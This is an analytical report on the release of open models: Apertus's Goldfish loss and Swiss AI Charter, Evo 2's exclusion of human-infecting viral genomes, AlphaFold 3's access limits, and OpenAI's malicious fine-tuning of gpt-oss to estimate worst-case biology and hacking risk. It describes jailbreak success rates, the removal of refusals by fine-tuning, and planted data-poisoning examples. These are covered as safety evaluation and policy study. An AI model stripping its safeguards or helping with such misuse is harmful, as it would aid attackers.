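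loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigns to it. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped.

A passage of 500 tokens would have about ten gaps. A model reciting it would have to guess at each gap, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the sentence differ from the original. The gaps must fall in the same places whenever the passage appears, or the model could learn the missing tokens from another copy. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens therefore determines whether the software skips a token.

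To test this, the researchers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data and repeated them between one and 128 times. They then gave the model the beginning of each passage, up to 5,000 tokens long, and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. The overlap averaged about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the model had never seen, and barely rose after 128 repetitions. The team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model without the Goldfish loss for comparison, so the evidence that this loss caused the low overlap comes partly from smaller models.

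The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model largely reproduced 22, from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works, with different line breaks and spacing. Changing one of the 50 tokens before a gap can move the gap, so the model learned from one copy the tokens that were hidden in another. The model might reproduce popular song lyrics and widely reposted news articles for the same reason, and their owners are more likely to object.

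Among the planted passages that Apertus recalled best, it seemed to recall those from the first 9 trillion tokens better than later ones, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Pythia's designers, by contrast, found that a passage's position in training made no difference to whether a model memorised it.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles for questions on which people's values differ. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages. Some articles concern accuracy and courtesy. Under those related to AI safety, the model should refuse harmful requests, leave final decisions to humans, and show no sign of self-preservation or power-seeking.

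The team used the charter in these steps:

1. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sorted about 450,000 prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones.
2. Several Llama and Qwen models, and Apertus itself, wrote answers to each prompt.
3. For the 72,698 controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B read the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. An existing scoring model rated answers to the others.
4. The team trained Apertus to favour answers that ranked highly among its own attempts.

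The team tested the sorting against 800 human judgements, and the best version agreed with 73% of them. People often disagreed with each other, which suggests that "controversial" is hard to define.

This procedure makes Apertus less independent than its open data suggests. As with some of Olmo 3's synthetic data, outsiders cannot trace the text generated by Llama and Qwen back to those models' training data, or check whether the owners of that data had opted out.

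The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral replies, agreement with each article of the charter ranged from 93% to 99%. This is weak evidence of a public mandate, because respondents saw a finished text and few people would oppose accuracy or preventing harm. A harder test would have been to ask respondents what the model should do when two articles conflict. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to wider revision.

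### What compliance cost in performance

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured how the licence rules affect the model's performance. They fine-tuned copies of a partly trained 8-billion-parameter Apertus on the same post-training collection, with and without the material that the rules exclude. They report that excluding it lowered the average score over 13 tests by 5.8%, though the individual scores they publish give a fall of 6.7%.

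Almost all of this came from two ways of marking the MMLU test. The score fell from 53.8% to 39.1% on one, and from 51.3% to 25.3% on the stricter one. Scores on the other 11 tests did not change overall. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so the filter could not have removed what that model already knew. It may have removed examples that taught the model how to set out its answers. The average score on tests in several languages fell by about 4%.

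The finished model trailed open-weight models of similar size by much more than this:

| Test (%) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
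| HarmBench (harmful requests met; lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

The restrictions on data that some users blame probably did reduce performance, but other causes seem larger. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme that has adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that being truly open source means giving up some data and some performance. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was too low, but it had no time to test other values. It also left out reinforcement learning, which most rival models had received and which improves mathematics and coding in particular. Ai2's Olmo 3.1, which came out three months later with fully open data and less than half as many parameters, scored 86.4 on MMLU. Ai2 did not follow all the Swiss rules, but its result suggests that open data alone does not explain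 the gap.

### The first year

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it failed basic questions. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Lavrovsky replies that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt, and that the team never meant it to rival ChatGPT.

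Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. For comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has had over three million downloads in a single month. Lavrovsky also reports at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 modified versions, which are better indicators of use.

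Some users chose Apertus for its languages or because they can run it themselves. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, so officials don't have to send people's immigration papers to a commercial provider. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour runs it in its newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical AI.

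Current AI, a partnership founded at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, also chose Apertus after comparing open-weight models for the origin of their data, openness, governance and languages. The partnership is raising $2.5 billion over five years to build a public alternative to commercial AI. It built Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot, on Apertus in seven weeks. Users can see which software tools the chatbot is using and delete all their data with one click. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* states that Current AI and its partners, not EPFL, operate the service and handle users' data. Current AI and its partners therefore decide on any filters or monitoring.

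Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested it in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city. The new version gave more useful answers than the first and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still did worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources, the quality Liip values most. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client. Artificialy likes it for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

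### Did compliance make the model safer?

The Apertus team recognised that anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and concluded that protection had to begin with the training data. The same reasoning led EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute to filter out hazardous biology. But the Apertus filters screen for owners' objections, personal details and abusive language. A virology paper under an open licence would pass all of them, and a law-abiding developer has most reason to collect openly licensed text of this kind.

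Apertus had mixed results on safety tests. On HarmBench, the larger model complied with 10% of direct harmful requests and 36% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. The team deliberately did not train it to resist jailbreaks, leaving that to whoever deploys the model. On another test, it performed about equally well in 12 languages, which is useful because people sometimes evade safeguards by translating a request. The licence rules, if anything, made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse on tests of social bias and recognising toxic text.

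The team also tested prompts by hand, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing that justified delaying the release. Releasing the model was reasonable because stronger open-weight models were already available and the marginal risk was probably small. Manual tests like these would be weak evidence for releasing a model as capable as today's best. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* lists a broader set of tests for the new version, including WMDP, whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used to measure hazardous knowledge.

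Compliance brought clearer benefits for privacy, but these are also limited because released weights cannot be recalled. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to delete information about them. For the first version, the team promised a filter that users could apply to the model's output to honor these requests. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509* still says that no filter is available. For version 1.5, the team plans to remove the data from its training text, release new weights at least twice a year and ask everyone to switch to them, though it cannot force them to. Version 1.5 also continued from the first version's weights, so deleting a page from the new training data does not undo what the model had already learned from it.

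The use policy has a similar weakness. People who download version 1.5 from Hugging Face must give their contact details and accept a list of acceptable uses. But Apache 2.0 lets them pass the model on, and a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out in *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM* that the next recipient only has to follow Apache 2.0. BLOOM's licence, by contrast, required anyone who passed the model on to apply the same restrictions.

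Safety researchers gain more from the openness than from the legal compliance. The OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an independent rating from September 2025, records that the team had published its data, code and intermediate weights. The main thing it found missing was a scientific paper, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues have since published at the ACL conference in July 2026. Besides the book passages, the team planted a small set of artificial examples for studying data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts text into a training set to change how a model behaves. Researchers know what those examples were and when they appeared in training, so they can look for their effects in a model nearly six times the size of the largest Pythia.

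Apertus is a good precedent for handling training data lawfully but a much weaker one for deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. The EU AI Act did not require Apertus's developers to address that question because the model stayed below the systemic-risk threshold. If Apertus 2.0 crosses that threshold, its university developers will have the same legal duty as OpenAI or Google to assess and reduce systemic risks.

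## Evo 2: an open biology model with dangerous data left out

Evo 2 is a fully open model of DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, built it with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025 for research on disease and new treatments. Its developers left out the genomes (complete genetic sequences) of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms because of what the model might learn from them, whereas the Apertus team had removed text mainly to respect the law and people's rights.

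### How a genome language model works

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. Developers train a genome language model on long strings of these letters, much as they train OLMo or Apertus on text. Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide from the ones before it, without anyone having to label the genes. It picks up patterns that evolution has left in genomes, such as where the coding parts of a gene begin and end. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that researchers can then fine-tune the model for tasks such as finding the stretches of DNA that control genes.

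Evo 2 can write new DNA one letter at a time. It can also help to judge whether a mutation is harmful. The model gives each letter a probability, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole sequence. A researcher calculates this for the normal sequence and for the mutated one, and compares them:

Δ = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(normal sequence)

If Δ is −4.6, for example, the model assigns the mutated sequence a probability about 100 times lower than the normal one. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that the model scores as very improbable is more likely to damage the organism. This method doesn't require examples of patients with the disease.

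### Who built Evo 2 and what they released

Scientists from Stanford and the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses worked with Arc and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spent part of a sabbatical on making the training efficient. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) and a comparison by Nvidia give these figures:

| Measure | Evo 2 |
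|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion and 40 billion (two versions) |
| Training data | Over 9.3 trillion nucleotides |
| Genomes in the data | Over 128,000, from bacteria to humans |
| Longest sequence it can process at once | About 1 million nucleotides |
| Processors | Over 2,000 Nvidia H100s, for several months |

Three months on 2,000 processors would be about 4.3 million processor-hours, which would cost nearly $9 million at $2 an hour. That is more than Ai2 spent on the final training of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and less than the Swiss institutions spent on the larger Apertus.

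The developers published the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model. They also opened a website, Evo Designer, for people who do not want to run the model themselves. By the time *Nature* published the research in 2026, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face and the training data more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

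### What scientists have done with it

Some mutations in the gene BRCA1 greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. In Arc's best-known result, Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which BRCA1 variants were harmless and which might cause disease. Reliable predictions could save months of laboratory work on variants that doctors find in patients but cannot interpret.

Evo 2 has performed less well on other genes. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the smaller version of the model on ACVRL1, a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant as more harmful than a harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. On 39 variants that several predictors had all scored, Evo 2 reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor. The sample is small, but the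 result suggests that doctors should not rely on Evo 2's raw scores.

Other researchers get more out of the model by using its internal signals, which requires more than black-box access. Goodfire, an interpretability company that had helped Arc examine Evo 2, worked with the Mayo Clinic to train a predictor on those signals. The predictor scored 0.997 on 839,000 variants from many genes.

Researchers at Arc also used a fine-tuned Evo 2 to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, and these did not affect unrelated bacterial strains. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, reported in August 2026 that some scientists feared misuse of the technique. Although these viruses infect only bacteria, the experiment shows that a model of this kind can help design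 a working virus, so it matters which viruses the model is trained on.

### The decision to leave viruses out

Arc and its partners excluded from Evo 2's training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They had done the same with the first Evo model. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised them on responsible development. She and Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, are among the Evo 2 paper's co-authors.

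No regulator seems to have required this. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply, since Evo 2 generates DNA rather than language, images or video. Arc's accounts of the release mention no outside body with the power to delay it. One of the developers told Stanford University (2025) that they "needed to share Evo 2 quickly" because it might help with human disease.

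To test the effect of leaving out the dangerous data, Evo 2's developers first measured how well the model predicted the genomes of human viruses and the effects of changes in them, and found it weak at both. They then tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses, and the Arc Institute describes the output as "effectively random".

These tests are good evidence about the model as Arc released it, but they don't show what it could do after further training. *Nature* published the research about a year after Arc released the weights, so peer review could improve the account of the safeguard but could not influence the decision to release the model.

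Full openness did bring one advantage here, since outsiders can search the training data and confirm that the viruses are missing.

### Does the exclusion survive fine-tuning?

Several people who had advised on Evo 2 tested this themselves. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues, including Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, so the fine-tuning had restored some general knowledge of such viruses. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, it scored an AUROC of 0.6, only a little better than guessing.

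*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly found that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases. It also found signs that such models may contain some relevant information even without fine-tuning, perhaps because viruses share features with the organisms that developers keep in the data.

Neither result shows how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses included. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere made this comparison with smaller protein models, which they trained both with and without viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that filtering worked well on unmodified models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36%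 as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins they gained 99% as much, so filtering took almost nothing away from ordinary users.

Fine-tuning then restored the performance of even the largest filtered model for about $80 of processor time. The cost could be quite different for Evo 2, which is larger and a different kind of model. But the study is evidence that excluding the data would not be a lasting barrier to a skilled person with suitable data. Undoing the filtering in EleutherAI's language models was also cheap.

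All these studies measured predictions on a computer. Making a working pathogen would also take laboratory skill, equipment and materials. The evidence therefore supports leaving viruses out of the training data, which takes little effort and keeps the ability to predict viral sequences from anyone who uses the model unmodified. It gives much weaker support for the idea that this exclusion alone would make a far more capable biology model safe to publish.

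### Proposals to control a narrow class of data

If fine-tuning on the missing data can undo the safeguard, the data itself also needs protection. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed in 1975 on precautions for genetic engineering. Hernandez-Boussard, Pannu and others then worked out a scheme for such controls. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) argued for data controls in *Science*.

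Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels are based on what an AI model could learn from the data, from the general make-up of viruses that infect complex organisms to the changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form. Controls become stricter at each level. About 1% of data would be restricted, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu. The scheme draws on laboratory safety levels and genetic privacy rules, according to Lawfare.

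For the lower restricted levels, data providers could check who users are, log what they download and watch for unusual activity. The most sensitive data would stay in "trusted research environments", secure computers to which approved scientists send their code. Staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already use patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have not yet handled large AI training runs, and a scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights away.

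The scheme is also meant to help open models. If the data needed to undo a safeguard is hard to get, developers have less to fear from publishing weights. Developers would also no longer have to decide alone what to exclude. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out viral data, but their choice does not bind anyone else.

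NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar levels for the models themselves. NTI is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Under the framework, developers would rate each tool's risk and verify the users of riskier ones. This form of structured access could work for future models but not for Evo 2, which anyone can already copy.

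### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is that much relevant data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues apply their scheme only to newly created data, so existing public data would stay available. They expect the new data to matter most because they think models learn less from lists of viral sequences than from experiments that link a change in a virus to its effects, and many of those experiments have yet to be done. They concede that this is an assumption, and that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models can do without the experimental data, the controls would have less effect than their designers hope.

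Researchers who study outbreaks have a different worry, that access controls could slow the response to a new virus. A biologist at the University of Virginia asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how the levels would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks Moderna and BioNTech were using open data to choose vaccine candidates. Much of the early research on how the virus entered human cells might have fallen into the upper levels.

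The proposal addresses this by having governments lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The Virginia critique, which is otherwise favorable to the scheme, replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak would become. An expert panel would have had to decide before the facts were clear, and perhaps before it had ever met. An automatic exception for newly discovered pathogens would avoid the delay. But data released under it would stay public after the emergency, as published weights do, so governments would permanently lose some control.

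Scientists outside well-known institutions could also find it harder to prove they are legitimate, and checks take time even for those who pass. Pannu said in the Axios interview that "legitimate researchers should have access", but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a clear, narrow rule agreed in advance would burden science less than restrictions imposed in a panic after an incident. This seems right, provided the rule stays narrow.

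Developers could meet some of the need by training a model so that its hazardous knowledge sits in a small part of the network, then deleting that part from the version they publish. Vetted virologists could use the complete model under structured access, while everyone else downloaded the reduced one.

Governments have not yet settled how these ideas fit with international agreements on sharing pathogen data. In a February 2026 letter, a group of organisations and academics complained to World Health Organization members that negotiators were neglecting biosecurity in the part of the Pandemic Agreement that covers such sharing (IT for Change, *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations*, 2026).

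### AlphaFold 3: what happened when a developer held a model back

Google DeepMind took a more restrictive approach with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. When *Nature* published the work in May 2024, scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial purposes and with a limited choice of molecules. The paper outlined the algorithms but did not include working code, which many biologists had expected because DeepMind had published the code of AlphaFold 2.

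More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to GEN, a biotechnology news magazine. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024) reported their objections that turning the outline into working code would take months and that outsiders could not fully check the results. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief seemed to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for the restrictions, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly said so. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, instead spoke of balancing access for scientists against the wishes of DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet.

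DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code in November 2024, six months after the paper. Goddard (2024) told fellow users in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that the licence was non-commercial and that approval to download the weights took two or three days. DeepMind still grants access to the weights at its "sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

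By then other groups were building their own versions. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 as open source, and the MIT Jameel Clinic lists a US defence programme on medical countermeasures among its funders. The OpenFold consortium, led from Columbia University, followed in October 2025 with a preview of OpenFold3, which companies and academics may use freely. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, OpenFold3 still differs from the original because DeepMind had not specified some of its technical settings. Drug companies, which could not use DeepMind's version commercially, began using OpenFold3 even before its official release.

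Holding AlphaFold 3 back therefore gained DeepMind between a few months and a year and a half, and it caused much duplicated work. It also left decisions about safeguards to whoever rebuilt the model. A developer that withholds a model for safety can expect the same if it publishes the method and thousands of scientists want the tool. Evo 2's developers faced less of this pressure because few of their users needed what they withheld. Most biologists can work with Evo 2 as it is, and the virologists who can't are few enough to vet.

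## gpt-oss: testing for the worst case before release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before doing so, its researchers built harmful versions of the larger model to find out how dangerous it could become, and OpenAI used the results to help decide whether to publish. Evo 2's advisers reported a test of this kind after that model's weights were public.

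### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, though not everyone at OpenAI agreed, according to a transcript posted by Willison. Altman announced an open-weight reasoning model on 31 March. ActuIA reports that OpenAI postponed it in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough, and again in July to allow more safety tests. Altman explained the second delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

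The larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single high-end processor. It came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on general tests of reasoning and coding. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

### Measuring the most harmful version

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had mostly estimated the risk of misuse by counting how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this measures only the version the developer releases, not the versions others could make by fine-tuning it. The developer should therefore build and test the most harmful version that a capable adversary could make.

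Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this "malicious fine-tuning". They made one version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and trained two more to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They describe the training only in general terms and did not release the modified weights.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss would reach High, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly raise the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general.

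### The biology tests

The team compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking a closed model. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

One of the four internal tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and another required long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model had to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench involved the same task with unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves. The model scores below come from Papernotes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight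 LLMs*, and the expert figures come from OpenAI.

| Test (%) | gpt-oss before modification | Modified gpt-oss | Best of the other open-weight models | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
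| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The long-answer test shows why refusal rates are misleading. The original model scored zero because it refused every question, but it had the knowledge to answer, and it scored far higher than the experts once the refusals were removed. On the two tests of laboratory procedures, modifying the model helped very little, and it still scored well below both o3 and the experts.

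Wallace and colleagues write that the modified model beat o3 by one point on practical know-how, while OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead. Either way, the two were very close.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio still found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

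### The hacking tests

The team tested hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On challenges meant for professionals, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3. The team also set up five small simulated networks for models to attack from beginning to end, and no model completed any of them without help.

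Extra training made little difference here because the original model had never refused these tasks and most of its failures had little to do with security. For example, it misjudged how long commands would take or gave up too early on promising approaches.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of professional challenges the model would solve within *k* attempts with the formula

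share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. They calculated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

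### What the outside reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

Several of these changes made the tests harder to dismiss. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench because ProtocolQA's published procedures might have been in the models' training data. It also replaced an outdated virology test, separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by inability, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an adversary would have.

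OpenAI explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Use a stronger set-up in every test**, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High**, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that no other test gave the same information.
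- **Measure how well an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give.** OpenAI replied that closed models did not refuse most of its test questions, because the questions were harmless, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The last reply is reasonable, but it reveals a weakness in the tests. An attacker might use a closed model for most of a project and an open one only for the parts the closed model refuses, and tests that use harmless questions cannot measure how much that would help.

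METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. This was more outside scrutiny than Ai2 or the Arc Institute described for their releases, but the reviewers had no power to stop the release of gpt-oss.

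### From the results to the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish. The reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. The modified model was close to the most dangerous version a capable adversary could make.
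2. Its test scores were a fair guide to the harm it could help someone do.
3. It performed no better overall than o3, which was below High.
4. Other open-weight models were nearly as capable, so the marginal risk was small.
5. A release that stays below High and adds little marginal risk is acceptable.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this combination of an absolute and a relative limit was the right rule, provided OpenAI would have withheld the model if the answers had been different.

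### Was the simulated adversary strong enough?

OpenAI assumed an adversary with machine learning experts, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget that could reach millions of dollars, comparable to the cost of gpt-oss-120b's final training run. The team also used OpenAI's internal training software, which was probably better than anything most attackers had in 2025. The test very likely overstates what a fraudster or a small extremist group could do.

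The test may understate what others could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and had gaps, and that they gave the model fairly simple tools. They also did no additional pretraining. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario left out better-resourced groups. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and release the new model, which someone else could then misuse.

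OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge by filtering its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. To see whether this worked, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from putting the missing data back, but they note that they did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues got a much clearer effect in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because they removed every document their filter flagged.

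Another gap is that OpenAI specified its adversary's skill and money but not how long the adversary could keep working. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe an adversary by six attributes, including these three, before they begin testing. OpenAI's team tested the model with the methods of mid-2025, but people who downloaded the weights can apply whatever methods researchers invent later.

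The test is therefore best read as a high estimate for ordinary criminals working alone and a lower bound for a well-funded laboratory.

### Do the tests predict real harm?

Most of the biology tests substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones, and all of them assess written answers. A model that cannot find the mistake in a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one, so low scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are useful evidence. High scores would be harder to interpret, since a person would still need materials, equipment and manual skill.

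Much of the argument rests on the comparison with o3, which was close to the High threshold, according to METR. It had already passed the expert level on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The modified gpt-oss matched o3 in most respects, so the judgement that gpt-oss was below High depended heavily on the kind of laboratory troubleshooting that ProtocolQA tests. OpenAI has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave to troubleshooting.

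Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology results. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but still thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

The comparison with other open-weight models has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not modify the three Chinese models as it did gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But the test scores also leave out ease of use, which Wallace and colleagues mention as a factor they did not measure. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware than gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss is easier to run and modify even where the scores are equal.

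### The ratchet

Researchers developed the idea of marginal risk during the American dispute over open weights. If developers judge each release only by its marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, a score of 60 counts as High, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Developers agree that a gain of up to four points adds little risk, and five of them publish models in turn:

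| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model so far | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes the marginal test, yet the last one reaches High. If each extra point would enable another 50 people to carry out an attack, the five releases together add 1,000 people, but each developer considers only the 200 added by its own release. Noisy tests make this worse, because if scores vary by four points from one run to the next, each developer can truthfully report no clear difference from the previous model.

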